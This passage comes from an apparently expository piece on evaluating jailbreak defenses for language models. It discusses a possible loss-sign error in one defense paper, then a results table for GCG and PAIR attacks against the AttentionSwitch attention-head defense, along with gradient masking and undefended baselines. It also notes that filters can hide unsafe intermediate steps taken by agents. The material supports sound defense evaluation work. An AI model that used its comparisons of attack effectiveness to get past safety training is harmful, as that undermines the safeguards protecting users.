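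The sign could be a misprint in the paper, with the correct sign in the code. Plotting $d$ over a run or reversing the sign, as Carlini did with SABRE, would show whether the code has the same error.

Derya and Sunar attribute the low success rate to a conflict between the attacker's two goals, since suppressing refusal moves the internal state away from the harmless pattern. Their measurements only partly support this. The earlier attack had moved harmful prompts towards the values of harmless ones at the layer where it operated, and they drifted back only at a deeper layer. The defense may be truly resistant, but the evidence is weak until someone checks the loss and runs the attack for longer. Derya and Sunar tested one model and leave attacks on the embeddings to future work.

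### Diagnostics in a recent defense paper

*AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) presents a defense that strengthens or weakens the output of selected attention heads, the parts of a language model that pass information between tokens. The paper includes attacks run directly against the defended model and the same attacks on the undefended one, both of which many earlier evaluations lacked. The table shows the results, converted to attack success rates, for 235 requests per model.

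| Model | GCG, undefended | GCG, defended | PAIR, undefended | PAIR, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.4% | 1.7% | 28.5% | 21.7% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 41.7% | 28.5% | 62.1% | 27.7% |
| OpenChat-3.5-7B | 64.7% | 12.3% | 69.8% | 24.7% |
| Vicuna-13B | 28.1% | 9.8% | 52.8% | 7.7% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 8.5% | 3.0% | 42.1% | 10.6% |

PAIR, which uses no gradients, clearly beats GCG on three of the five defended models. The weakness of GCG's search explains most of the difference, because PAIR also beats GCG on all five undefended models. Without the undefended results for comparison, the gap would look like masking. On DeepSeek and Vicuna, the defense hurts PAIR more than GCG, whereas masking would mainly hurt GCG because it relies on gradients.

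The results for Llama-3.1 are harder to interpret. The defense lowers GCG's success rate by 7.7 points and PAIR's by 6.8, but GCG loses about four fifths of its successes and PAIR about a quarter. GCG succeeded on only 22 requests before the defense and 4 after it, too few to tell whether gradient masking contributed. A gradient attack that barely works on the undefended model can't serve as a control. A stronger version of GCG or an attack on the embeddings would be more informative.

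Results for the undefended model also show how much a defense adds. Over nine attacks, most of them not adapted to the defense, AttentionSwitch rejected 99.6% of harmful prompts on Llama-3.1 after training on 30 examples, but the undefended model already rejected 87.5%. In a survey of jailbreak research, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that the success rate on a defended model can mislead on its own, and that evaluators should report the gain over the model's own safety training. They also found that when a model plans and uses tools, a filter can make the final reply safe while earlier steps remain unsafe. An evaluator who judges only the reply would record a failed attack, even though the attack had already influenced what the system did.
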